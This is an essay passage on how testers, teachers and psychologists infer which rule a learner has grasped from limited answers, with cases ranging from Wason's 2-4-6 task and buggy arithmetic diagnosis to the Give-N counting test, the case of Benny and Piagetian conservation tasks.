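Eight people's ratings are some evidence about which rules human learners find natural, but different rules may be simplest for a machine. A machine that stores each number in eight bits, for example, can represent only 0 to 255. If it drops any bits that don't fit, it adds correctly up to 255 but gives 44 for 200 + 100, because 300 − 256 = 44. This looks as odd as quus to a teacher, but it is the simplest way for the machine to add, and the correct answer would need extra circuits.

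One reply is that a tester can base her prior on what she knows about the machine. An engineer who knows that the machine uses eight bits will try 255 + 1 straight away, and someone who has tested many machines of the same design can count how often each fault appeared. Both need information beyond the answers of the machine being tested, and there may be little of it for a new design.

Another reply is that people can build machines with priors like their own. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a learner that states its candidate rules in ordinary language, even for problems unrelated to language. A language model suggests the rules, and a prior over them steers the learner towards generalisations that people find natural. This is encouraging for machines built this way, but a tester can't assume that other machines share the prior.

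Choosing cases on which the rules differ also lets a tester rely less on her prior. Suppose one tester starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for addition over some rival rule, another starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, and the machine errs once in a hundred answers. A few such cases will convince them both which of the two rules the machine follows. This works only for rivals that at least one of them has thought of.

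### Two, four, six

People often fail to choose such cases. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but the students had to discover this themselves. They wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set conformed. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident that they had found it.

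Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, most often "increasing in intervals of two", and one never announced a rule. Nine of the 22 later announced at least one more wrong rule.

Like the tester, the students had to work out someone else's rule from a few cases. A student who suspects "increasing by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will learn that the set fits the true rule, but it fits both rules, so the result doesn't favor either one. A single set such as 2, 4, 7 separates them. The six successful students tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, and the 22 others averaged fewer than four. For each set that fitted the reasons they had given so far, the successful students tried 1.79 that didn't, while the others tried 0.24.

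Students didn't always test a different rule after hearing that theirs was wrong. In just over half of cases, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted the rule that Wason had rejected. One student seems to have changed the wording more than the rule when she announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that the differences were equal, then that one always adds the same number.

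Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs in a task that doesn't look scientific. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, think this is too harsh. They call the students' habit of trying cases they expect to fit a *positive test strategy*. Such a test can refute a guess, because the answer may be no, but it couldn't here because Wason's rule was much broader than the guesses that 2, 4, 6 suggests.

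Klayman and Ha work out when the strategy is sound. Suppose that a fraction t of all cases fit the true rule and that the guess covers about the same fraction. Then

chance that an expected "yes" is really "no" = ((1 − t)/t) × chance that an expected "no" is really "yes".

If t is below one half, testing an expected "yes" is more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have an illness, and a doctor's list of signs picks out 100 people, 60 of whom are ill. Examining someone it picks out will reveal an error 40% of the time. The other 40 ill people are spread among the 9,900 it doesn't pick out, so examining one of those 9,900 will reveal an error only 0.4% of the time.

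In Wason's task, the guess "increasing by two" was far narrower than the true rule, "increasing order". Of the million ordered sets of three numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 are in increasing order and only 96 go up by two each time. Testing any of those 96 cannot refute the guess, whereas testing a random set from the rest has a 16% chance of refuting it. Klayman and Ha's defence holds when a tester has reason to think her guess covers about as many cases as the true rule. A doctor who knows how common an illness is may have such a reason, but a student in Wason's experiment did not.

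### Finding the fault in a pupil's arithmetic

Teachers face the same choice of cases when a pupil's answers are wrong. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who made a consistent error in addition, though his teacher thought for much of a school year that his mistakes were random. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. Given a word problem that called for 2,975 + 1,828, he answered 3,191.

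A faulty method can also pass many tests. Another pupil in the report adds each new carry to the earlier ones, as a child might if she counted carries on her fingers and forgot to fold them back. For 328 + 917, she answers 1,345 instead of 1,245. But she gets every sum of two-digit numbers right when the total is less than 100, so a teacher could set thousands of those without finding the fault.

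Brown and colleagues wrote a program that breaks arithmetic into small steps and stores faulty versions of each step alongside the correct one. To diagnose a pupil, the program tries the faulty versions, alone and in combination, until it reproduces the pupil's answers. Brown and colleagues list more than twenty wrong answers that simple faults can produce for 15,300 − 9,522. The table compares three common faults on that problem and on three shorter ones.

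| Method | 58 − 23 | 71 − 26 | 62 − 48 | 15,300 − 9,522 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 35 | 45 | 14 | 5,778 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 35 | 55 | 26 | 14,222 |
| Writes 0 if the top digit is smaller | 35 | 50 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Borrows ten but doesn't reduce the next column | 35 | 55 | 24 | 16,888 |

The first problem can't detect any of the faults. The second detects all of them, but an answer of 55 leaves two possible explanations. In the third and fourth problems, every method gives a different answer, so either problem would identify the pupil's method if these were the only four possibilities and she made no slips.

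The University of Melbourne's *Example completed diagnostic test for subtraction* shows the same differences in a ten-question test, with six example pupils who each use a faulty method. All six get the first question right. On the fourth, where the answer is 503, they give 413, 513, 593, 603, 600 and 697. All six also get the eighth question wrong, but two of them give the same answer, 400. A marker who records only right and wrong would learn the same amount from questions 4 and 8, and would lose most of the information in question 4, where each faulty method gives a different answer.

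Choosing good problems takes some practice. Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY in which the computer plays a pupil with a hidden fault and a trainee teacher sets it problems. One trainee set only sums with a one-digit number at the bottom, and concluded that the pupil wrote the bottom digit after the top number. The game then asked how the pupil would answer 8 + 12. The trainee said 812, but the pupil's answer was 128, because the fault was to attach a single digit to the end of the other number, whether that digit was on the top or the bottom. Brown and colleagues advise keeping at least two hypotheses in mind and choosing problems that separate them.

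The researchers tested 24 trainee teachers before and after about an hour and a half with the game. The trainees correctly explained 55 of a possible 168 consistent faults before playing and 75 afterwards. This increase probably overstates the general benefit, because the study had no comparison group and the researchers had made sure that the game included faults from the second test.

Some faults cannot be told apart by the answers they produce. Brown and colleagues describe a pupil who adds each column without carrying, counts the carries and writes that count at the front of the answer, so that 38 + 46 becomes 174. Another pupil puts the carried 1 to the left of the next digit, turning the 3 into 13, and also gets 174. The two methods always give the same answers, so a teacher has to watch the pupils work to know which mistake to correct.

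Diagnosis also depends on having the right set of candidate rules. According to Brown and Van Lehn, later versions of the program analysed the work of thousands of pupils and helped the researchers compile a long catalogue of subtraction faults. Even so, Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that such programs failed to diagnose about half the children they analysed.

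One reason may be that children change their methods. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes VanLehn's observation that pupils shift back and forth among faults. On VanLehn's account, such a pupil has a stable but incomplete procedure. When she reaches a step she doesn't know, such as borrowing from a zero, she improvises. She may improvise differently the next time, so two problems of the same kind can produce answers that fit different faults. A tester who sets several problems of each kind has a better chance of finding the step where the pupil gets stuck.

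## How children are tested for the counting rule

Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what the words mean. To find out when a child understands counting, psychologists have to judge from a few small numbers whether she has grasped a rule that applies to every number. This rule, the *cardinal principle*, is that when you count a set by giving each thing one number word in the usual order, the last word you say is the number of things in the set.

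### Asking for five fish

The standard test is the *Give-N task*, which the psychologist Karen Wynn refined in the early 1990s. An experimenter gives the child ten to fifteen toy fish and a bowl that stands for a pond, and asks her to put, say, four fish in the pond. The experimenter usually asks for a larger number after a right answer and a smaller one after a wrong answer. In most studies, a child counts as knowing a number if she gives it correctly two times out of three. A child who gets one request in ten wrong will meet this standard for a given number 97% of the time. A child who puts in anywhere from 1 to 15 fish at random will meet it about 1% of the time.

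Wynn found that the younger children were mostly "grabbers". They could give one, two or perhaps three fish, but took a handful when she asked for larger numbers. Some could count the handful but still did not use the result to correct it. The "counters", mostly older than three and a half, counted the fish out and were about as accurate with large numbers as with small ones. After following children over time, Wynn concluded that they learn what the small number words mean before they learn the cardinal principle.

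Grabbers might know more than they show if handing over fish is hard for them for some other reason. Le Corre and colleagues (2006), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, checked this with a task in which children only had to point. Each child saw two cards, one with one more sheep than the other, and had to point to the card that matched a number word. Children who could reliably give only one object chose correctly when one of the cards showed a single sheep. When both cards showed more than one, they chose at chance. This suggests that they didn't know what the larger number words meant and weren't merely clumsy at producing sets.

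*Thirty Years of the Give-N Task* (Wege, Bourque and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 210 articles that used the task, covering more than 15,000 children. Among studies that set a minimum number of objects a child must give to be credited with the cardinal principle, 56% set it at six, 38% at five and 6% at four. Researchers who stop testing at six assume that a child who can give six objects can give any number she can count to.

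That would follow if every child had either learned up to four number words separately or grasped the principle, because a request for five or six fish would then tell the two groups apart. But a child might have learned "five" and "six" separately, without grasping the principle, and she would pass too.

### Children who pass at six and fail at eight

To look for such children, Rovero, Berkowitz and Shusterman, in *Continuity and Discontinuity in Children's Number Acquisition*, tested 144 three- and four-year-olds. They asked every child who could give four fish to also give five, six, seven and eight, three times each in a mixed order. Of these children, 102 passed at every number. Two passed only up to five, four only up to six, and five only up to seven, so about one in ten of those who passed at five failed at a larger number. Another 11 children failed at one number but passed at a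 larger one.

Slips could account for some of this. If children who understand the principle slip at random on one request in ten, about 3% will fail at any given number under the two-out-of-three standard. That would produce several children who failed only at eight, and roughly as many who failed at one number and passed at the next as Rovero and colleagues saw. It would hardly ever make a child fail at both seven and eight, as the six who stopped at five or six did. But slips may become more likely as sets get larger. The children who stopped at five, six or seven scored lower on a working memory test than those who passed at eight, after allowing for age, so some may have understood counting but lost their place.

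As Rovero and colleagues acknowledge, asking for nine fish might also have revealed children who could go no further than eight.

Even responses to requests for small numbers need interpretation. Suppose a child gives two fish when asked for two, but also when asked for three or four. In about half of the studies that Wege and colleagues examined in detail, the extra twos would count against the child's knowledge of "two". The cardinal principle is about counting, but only 8% of the studies that scored it took account of whether the child actually counted.

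### One more fish, one more word

A child who has grasped how counting works should also know that moving one word along the counting list means adding one thing, which psychologists call the *successor principle*. Sarnecka and Carey (2008), in *How Counting Represents Number*, tested this in 73 children aged two to four. An experimenter put four toy frogs in a box, told the child how many there were, added one more and asked whether there were now five or six. Children who had passed Give-N tended to choose correctly, while those who knew only the first few number words did not. Sarnecka and Carey took this as evidence that children who pass have understood something general about counting.

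Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, tested 84 children who had passed by Wynn's standard. Many didn't know which of two numbers in their own counting list was greater, or that neighbouring numbers differ by one. They did better with numbers around 5 than around 25, even if they could count beyond 30. So a child may know that five and one more make six without knowing what twenty-five and one more make, and the four-frog task tests a fact she may have learned separately.

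Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, tested 100 children aged four to seven on whether they could apply the successor principle to all the numbers they could count to, and whether they knew that every number has a next one. Children did not show either kind of knowledge until about five and a half or six, roughly two years after they learned to count out sets accurately.

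Children pass Give-N two years before they show the ability that researchers infer from it. This gap doesn't make Give-N a bad test of counting out small sets, but it does undermine the inference from passing at six to understanding numbers in general. Children who pass may also lack other abilities. Le, Schneider and Barner (2025), in *The Development of Cardinal Extension*, found that some children who could count large sets accurately did not infer, as adults do, that the same number word applies to two equal sets.

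Failing Give-N isn't conclusive either. In *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function*, Wege, Gilmore and Inglis found that children who had not yet passed the test already showed some understanding that each number is one more than the number before it.

### What comes after blicky-seven

Another test for a general rule asks only for number words, without the fish. The simplest version measures how far a child can count aloud, but a child who reaches 29 may have memorised 29 words. Starting in the middle of the list is harder. *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* describes a version in which the experimenter names a number, such as 7 or 13, and the child has to say the next four. Restarting from "one" counts as a failure.

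Sullivan, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Preschoolers Use Rules to Represent Their Count List?*, also used numbers that no child could have memorised. They tested 86 children aged three to six, with an average age of about four years and nine months. More than half couldn't count to 20 without a mistake, and only eight reached 100. The experimenter then introduced a made-up language in which the count goes "eighteen, nineteen, blicky", and asked questions such as what comes after "blicky-seven".

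The children were right on 42.5% of the questions with made-up words and 47.1% of those with ordinary English numbers. On the English questions, they were right 77.5% of the time within the range they could count and 30.4% of the time beyond it, so some of them could produce number words they had never reached by counting. A child who says "blicky-eight" can't have heard the word before, so she has applied a pattern to a new case.

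The pattern may be narrow, though. To answer "blicky-eight", a child only has to repeat "blicky" and move from seven to eight. Children found it much harder to say what comes after plain "blicky", where the question gives no example of how the words combine. They also heard "blicky-nine", but Sullivan and colleagues left those answers out of the analysis. That question has no right answer unless the child knows the name of the next ten, and many young counters stop at this point in the English list, at 29 or 39. The test gives good evidence that a child can count within a ten, but very little that she can go from one ten to the next.

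Chu, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Counting to Infinity*, found that four- and five-year-olds who had a productive counting rule, meaning they knew how to make new number words, were more likely to believe that numbers never end. But they found no direct link between the counting rule and the belief that one can always add 1.

### A count that starts again

Some psychologists, including Susan Carey, think that children infer the cardinal principle from the first few number words. The children learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean, notice that each word in the counting list means one more thing than the word before it, and conclude that the same holds for the rest. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, argue that this conclusion does not determine what the rest of the list is like.

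They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the numbers up to nine and have both concluded that adding one object means moving to the next number word. Fran goes on to learn ordinary counting. A mischievous parent teaches Jan a list that starts again after nine, so she says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for both eleven and twenty-one. Jan still follows her earlier conclusion, because she moves to the next word in her list whenever someone adds a cookie, just as Fran does.

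Jan would pass Give-N at six if there were only ten fish. She would also pass the test with the frogs, since one more than four is "five" in both her counting system and the standard one. A plate of ten cookies would show that her count starts again, but a parent could teach another child to start again at a hundred or a thousand.

Rips and colleagues distinguish this from Kripke's problem about plus and quus, which they say affects Fran and Jan equally. When the twins generalize, neither has heard of "ten" or of a list that loops, so they aren't choosing between continuing to "ten" and looping back. "The next word" has no meaning for them beyond nine. If this is right, a tester who asks which of the two counting rules a three-year-old has grasped may be asking about a rule the child doesn't have yet.

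Three further conditions would exclude loops and other oddities. The list must have a first word that never comes after another word, no two words may have the same next word, and every word must be reachable from the first. But these conditions define the natural numbers, so Rips and colleagues conclude that a child who already knew these conditions would not need the leap.

Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, reply that Jan goes wrong only because Rips and colleagues describe the leap too loosely. If "one" means exactly one, and each word refers to one more than the word before it, they think a child will arrive at the ordinary numbers. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, answer with a list in which the words from "one" to "nine" keep their usual meanings but "ten" follows both "nine" and "nineteen", so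 it refers both to one more than nine and to one more than nineteen. It seems reasonable to require that a number word have only one meaning, but the child would have to know this, and children of the same age learn lists that loop, such as the days of the week.

Some children think that ordinary numbers loop too. Rips and colleagues quote an interview with a child aged six years and two months who said that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, the child wished there were such a number but said there wasn't. No ordinary counting test would have revealed this, because at one number a second the child would have needed more than eleven days to reach the end of the list.

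Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, reply differently, with a computer model of a child learning number words. The model treats each possible set of meanings as a short program, favours simpler programs at the start, and compares them with examples of number words applied to sets. With few examples it settles on a program that handles only "one", then on programs that add "two" and "three". Given more examples, it switches to a program that works for its whole list of number words. If there is one thing, this program says "one"; otherwise it sets one thing aside, counts the others and says the next word. A program that repeats its own steps needs extra instructions, so the model adopts one only if the examples support it.

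This explains well why a child wouldn't take up Jan's system without being taught it, and it fits the sudden change Wynn observed. It answers the rest of the argument less well, because the model already has the list of number words and a way to find the next one, and Rips and colleagues were asking where a child gets a list that never ends.

### Invented words and the 90% criterion

Researchers who study how children learn grammar have also had to choose between testing new cases and watching ordinary performance. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and asked them to complete a sentence about the pair. A child who says "wugs" can't be repeating a plural she has heard. "Blicky-eight" is the same type of evidence for the counting rule.

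*Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) notes that children don't reliably pass the wug test until their first year of school, although they have learned the plural rule by the age of two. It attributes the gap to the demands of learning and using a new word in a laboratory. The wug test thus has the opposite fault to Give-N at six, which passes some children before they have learned the counting rule.

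Roger Brown's 1973 criterion uses everyday speech rather than invented words. Researchers record a child talking, find the places where adult grammar requires a certain form, such as a plural ending after "two", and say that the child has acquired the form if she supplies it in at least 90% of them. The threshold allows for slips, and the child needs no instructions. But she chooses what to talk about, so most of the cases may be familiar. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and others have objected that she might reach 90% by repeating phrases she has memorised.

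Children's use of "a" and "the" shows how hard this objection is to settle. Two-year-olds use the words almost without error. Yet a child typically uses only 20% to 40% of her "a" or "the" nouns with both words, as if she had memorised "the bathroom" and "a bath" as separate phrases. Charles Yang calculated how many nouns would appear with both if a speaker combined the words freely. Most nouns come up only a few times in a recording, and most go more often with one of the two words. A noun that comes up only once can't appear with both. If a noun comes up twice and goes with its usual word 82% of the time, the chance that it appears with both is 2 × 0.82 × 0.18, or about 30%.

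Vázquez Martínez and Yang report that in recordings of 12 children aged two to three, an average of 25.1% of the nouns appeared with both words. Yang's calculation predicts 24.2%, so the low figure is no evidence that the children lacked the rule. It doesn't prove they had it either, since memorised phrases could in principle produce the same percentage.

Mistakes can be more informative than correct speech. A child who says "foots" or "goed" probably hasn't copied the word from an adult, so she must be applying a rule. Her rule is not quite the adult one, which has exceptions she hasn't learned.

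### Benny and the answer key

Older children may hold wrong rules for years while passing every test their school sets. The best-known example is Benny, a twelve-year-old American pupil whom Erlwanger (1973) describes in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*. Since second grade, Benny had followed Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), in which pupils worked alone through a sequence of topics and moved on after scoring at least 80% on a test. He had completed more units than most of his class, and his teacher thought he was one of her best mathematics pupils.

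In interviews, Benny explained that he turned a fraction into a decimal by adding the top and bottom numbers and then deciding where to put the point. For example, 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. He also got 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and saw nothing wrong with the two having the same answer.

Some of his rules were right for one type of problem and wrong for another. To multiply decimals, he multiplied the digits as whole numbers and gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total. This is correct, and gave him .024 for .2 × .3 × .4. But he placed the point the same way when he added, so he got .07 for .3 + .4, a mistake nobody could have seen in a test of multiplication alone.

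He had several rules for fractions, depending on the denominators. He correctly added 3/10 and 4/10 to get 7/10. For 2/1 + 1/2, he added the numerators together and the denominators together, got 3/3, and answered 1. He thought there were a hundred different kinds of rules for fractions, and that someone very smart had invented them.

Benny applied his methods consistently and could explain them. The way his work was marked gave him a reason to keep a rule even when its answers were marked wrong.

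An assistant checked Benny's work against a key that listed one answer for each question. If the key had 1/2 and Benny wrote 2/4, the assistant marked it wrong. Benny rightly objected that the two were equal, but he wrongly concluded that his other rejected answers were also correct and just in the wrong form. He answered 1.0 to 2 + .8 and 2 8/10 to 2 + 8/10, and believed that these were the same answer. When the assistant marked an answer wrong, Benny looked for the pattern in the accepted answers and changed his own to match, which he called "a wild goose chase".

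So being marked wrong could change what Benny wrote without changing what he believed. He needed only four answers in five to match the key, and the assistant returned his work directly to him, so his teacher never saw his mistakes unless he brought them to her. He had no chance during the course to explain his methods to anyone.

Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, found 253 publications that cite the study of Benny. About a quarter of the citations use it to support the point that correct answers don't imply understanding. The study supports that point well, but a study of one boy can't show how common the problem is, and his course made the problem unusually easy to miss.

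Erlwanger gave Benny extra lessons twice a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny now correctly converted 29/10 to 2.9 and 8/100 to .08. He still gave .07 for .3 + .4 but .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, and he thought both answers were right because only the first question had decimals in it.

Practical measurements gave him more trouble. Benny was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm. He knew that their heights added up to 303.0 cm, but his own rule for adding decimals gave 30.30. He couldn't blame the answer key for the difference, and Erlwanger reports that he had begun to look for an explanation.

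## What asking for an explanation adds

Nobody at Benny's school knew how he placed his decimal points until Erlwanger asked him. Unlike a right answer, which covers one case, a stated rule also applies to cases nobody has tried. Suppose a pupil has written 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. If he says that he squares each term's position, adds the position and takes away 1, the next term must be 41 and the hundredth 10,099. If he says that after the 1 he is listing the primes that end in 1, 5 or 9, the next term must be 31. His explanation lets the teacher tell these rules apart before he writes another number.

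An explanation can also reveal a rival rule that the tester hadn't thought of. In a common test of children's reasoning, a child learns that stick A is longer than stick B and that B is longer than C, and then has to say whether A or C is longer. Chapman and Lindenberger (1992), in *Transitivity Judgments, Memory for Premises, and Models of Children's Reasoning*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs with two versions of this task. In one, the objects lay in order of size, so a child could get every answer right from position alone, while in the other, position didn't help. When children explained their right answers, they tended to say in the first version that A was longer because it was on the right, and in the second that A was longer because it was longer than B and B was longer than C.

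A tester who hears "because it's on the right" knows to try putting the longer stick on the left next. Two other results suggest that the children were describing what they really did. The version with the ordered objects was much easier, and younger children could solve it. Giving children more comparisons to keep in mind affected their answers only in the other version.

### How far an explanation shifts the odds

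By Bayes' theorem, an explanation raises the odds that a learner has grasped a rule if learners who have grasped it are more likely to give that explanation than learners who haven't. The odds are multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. If 60% of pupils who can add would explain carrying properly, and only 5% of those who can't would, a proper explanation makes the odds twelve times as high. In a class that chants "carry the one" every morning, the figures might be 95% and 80%, and the same words would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.2.

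A correct answer to 68 + 57 made the odds of addition over quus at least 99 times as high, so a tester who knows which rival rule to look for can learn more from one well-chosen sum than from an explanation. Explanations are more useful for detecting rival rules she hasn't thought of, because a learner who follows one may describe it.

A failure to explain the rule is also evidence, but often much weaker evidence than a good explanation. In the first class, 40% of the pupils with the rule and 95% of those without it would fail to explain it, so a failure divides the odds that a pupil has the rule by about 2.4. Among very young children, perhaps 5% of those with a rule and 0.5% of those without it could state it. A good explanation would then make the odds ten times as high, but a failure would lower them by less than 5%.

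### Formulas, tables and words learnt by heart

Wittgenstein points out in section 152 of the *Investigations* that the formula n² + n − 1 might occur to someone who doesn't understand the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. For example, a pupil could remember the formula from a classroom wall without knowing what the small 2 means.

In section 153, Wittgenstein objects to looking for a hidden process of understanding behind the formula. Even if we found something that happened every time someone understood, we would have no reason to say that it *was* the understanding. And if the process is hidden, we don't know what to look for. In section 154, he suggests that the circumstances in which the formula occurs to someone justify that person in saying that he can go on. Section 179 gives examples, such as that he has learnt algebra and has used formulas like this before. For a tester, then, a formula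 is better evidence from a pupil who has used a dozen others correctly, because such pupils seldom quote formulas they can't use.

A learner may also use the rule he states, but not as his teacher would. In section 162, a pupil copies print into handwriting using a table with printed letters in one column and handwritten ones in the other. In section 163, he consults the table but always writes b for A, c for B and so on, with a for Z. Wittgenstein says we should surely call this deriving the letters from the table, too. If the teacher asks this pupil for his rule, he will show her the same table she would have shown him.

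Words can mislead in the same way, as the sceptic's treatment of "count" showed. In a more ordinary classroom case, a pupil adding 38 and 46 writes the carried 1 in front of the 3 and gets 174. He can still truthfully say that he adds the units and carries the 1 to the tens.

The learner may also have memorised what to say. In section 159, someone who wants to pass as a reader of Cyrillic learns a Russian sentence by heart and recites it while looking at the page. He knows that he is pretending, but a learner's own experience doesn't settle whether he is reading. Section 160 describes a fluent reader who, perhaps because of a drug, feels that he is reciting from memory as he reads out a text he has never seen. It would be odd to conclude from this feeling that he wasn't reading.

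Another drugged man looks at five marks, which need not come from any real alphabet, and reads them as ABOVE. When he sees the same marks in reverse order, he reads EVOBA, and he interprets the marks the same way in further tests. Wittgenstein thinks we would be inclined to say that he has made up an alphabet and is reading it. The man with the Russian sentence would fail this test, because he has nothing to recite when the letters come in a new order.

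### The oral examination

Oral examiners also change the question to find out what a candidate has memorised. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replied to the objection that a machine might produce a sonnet without any thoughts or feelings behind it. He pointed out that examiners already commonly use his imitation game, now called the Turing test, with one of the players left out. They use this version, the *viva voce* or oral examination, to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

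Turing imagined an examiner questioning the author of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the author says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the author answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

A candidate who had memorised a commentary might have a reason ready for "summer's" but is unlikely to have one for every word the examiner could substitute. The reasons also have to fit together, since someone who rejects "spring" for its rhythm can't reject "winter's" for the same reason. Turing invented the conversation, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works. An examiner who asks the same follow-up questions every year will soon hear memorised answers to those too.

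### Judgements or explanations

Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about whether a child must explain a right answer to get credit. Many of the arguments concern the *conservation* tasks of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, which test whether children know that rearranging things doesn't change how many or how much there is. JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, describes the number task, in which a child sees a row of blue tokens and a matching row of red ones and says whether they have the same number. The experimenter then pushes the tokens in one row together and asks again. Many young children now say that the longer row has more. Piaget looked for a reason as well as a right answer, such as that nobody had added or removed any tokens.

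In *Judgments and explanations as criteria for the presence of cognitive structures* (1973), the psychologist Charles Brainerd argued for counting the judgement alone. A child may have the idea but not the words to explain it, so requiring an explanation leads to *false negatives*, children who have the idea but fail the test. Reese and Schack replied in 1974 that judgements alone lead to more *false positives*, children who pass without having the idea. A child can say "the same" by luck, or because she said it the first time.

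To see how the two errors trade off, imagine 200 children, half of whom have grasped the idea. Of those who have grasped it, 95% judge correctly, and 60% of those correct judges also give a good reason. Of those who haven't, 20% judge correctly, and 10% of those correct judges happen to give a reason that sounds good.

| Criterion | Have the idea and pass | Lack it but pass (false positives) | Have it but fail (false negatives) | Lack it and fail |
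|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement alone | 95 | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| Judgement and explanation | 57 | 2 | 43 | 98 |

Judgement alone misclassifies 25 children, and the stricter criterion misclassifies 45. If the percentages stay the same but the group is 1,000 younger children, of whom only 100 have the idea, judgement alone misclassifies 185, nearly all of them false positives, and the stricter criterion misclassifies 61. Which criterion is more accurate therefore depends on how common the idea is among the children tested.

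A tester who can record odds doesn't have to choose between the two criteria. In the group of 200, where the odds start even, a right judgement with a good reason raises them to 57 to 2. A right judgement without one raises them only to about 2 to 1, and a wrong judgement lowers them to 1 to 16. Brainerd's criterion discards useful information because it counts a right judgement the same with or without a good reason. The stricter criterion does too, because it counts a right judgement without a good reason the same as a wrong one.

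Requiring explanations can affect what researchers conclude about development. Children learn that one object keeps its quantity when its shape changes, and that two equal objects stay equal in quantity when one of them changes shape. Some studies had found that children learn these two ideas in a fixed order, while others had found no fixed order. In *A methodological analysis of developmental studies of identity conservation and equivalence conservation*, Brainerd and Frank Hooper attributed the failure to find an order to samples of older children and to the requirement for explanations, which they called a measurement error. They supported this with new data from preschool, kindergarten and third-grade children. But the requirement is an error only if children who can't explain their answers often have the idea, which is much of what the two sides disagreed about.

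Judgements can also produce false negatives. When JoVE repeated the token task with children aged four to six, 12% answered correctly if the experimenter moved the tokens on purpose, but 62% did so if a "naughty bear" seemed to disturb them by accident. Perhaps a child who watches an adult rearrange the tokens and repeat a question thinks the adult wants a new answer. Or perhaps some children ignored what the bear did and just repeated their first answer, so the accidental version produced false positives. If a child adds that the bear only pushed the tokens together, the tester has a way to decide whether the child understood the task or just repeated an answer.

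Researchers had the same argument about the sticks. According to Chapman and Lindenberger, Valerie Reyna and Brainerd objected that children can be "in full command of transitivity" without being able to put it into words. Reyna and Brainerd also thought that using the layout didn't show incompetence, since people who add on a scratch pad can still add. Chapman and Lindenberger answered that the layout is more like a set of objects for each number, which someone can count to find the total without adding. Their comparison seems better, because a child who goes by position will give wrong answers when the sticks are out of order.

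Chapman and Lindenberger, though, regard drawing a conclusion and justifying it to someone else as separate abilities, and they don't claim that explanations are a good measure of reasoning. They tried to measure whether children could draw a conclusion without relying on how well they justified it. A child who works out that A is longer than C from two comparisons has to remember both, but a child who goes by position doesn't, so they checked what 120 children in the first three grades remembered. The results were consistent with some children combining the comparisons and others reaching their answers in some other way.

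### Doing more than one can say

Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, found that children used a method before they could report it. They gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, which a child can solve by calculating or by seeing that the answer must be 18. The children worked on these problems once a week for eight weeks, and explained after each one how they had solved it. Some answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating, but said they had added and subtracted. Siegler and Stern counted this as unconscious use of the shortcut.

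Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut in this way before they first reported it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes the change as abrupt. Children took an average of 12 seconds on each of the three problems before they first used the shortcut unconsciously, and less than 3 seconds on the problem where they did. *Unconscious Insights* reports that 80% of them described the shortcut within five problems, so they didn't lack the words for it.

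One possible explanation for the delay comes from Siegler's computer model, in which a child can describe a method only when the number of times she has used it, multiplied by its average duration, passes a threshold. A fast method therefore needs more uses before she can describe it. Some of the reports may have a simpler explanation, since a child at school might say she calculated because she thinks she was supposed to. Either way, a tester who believed the first report would have been wrong about how the child got her answer.

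Children who used the shortcut hadn't always learned the right rule. Some children had four sessions in which every problem had the form A + B − B. They discovered the shortcut sooner than children who practised on a mixture of problems, but they also used it more often on new problems where it doesn't work, such as 18 + 24 + 24. They may have been following the rule "if the last two numbers match, say the first", which gives the same answers as the correct rule on every problem of the form they practised.

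In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed a general account of development in which children first master carrying out a skill, then re-represent what they know in more general forms, and can put it into words only at the end of this process. In an experiment she ran with Bärbel Inhelder in the 1970s, children had to balance blocks, some with a hidden weight at one end, on a narrow bar. Four- and five-year-olds balanced them by feel. Many six- and seven-year-olds did worse because they followed a general rule. They placed every block at its midpoint and decided that the weighted ones were impossible to balance. Children of eight or nine succeeded with both kinds.

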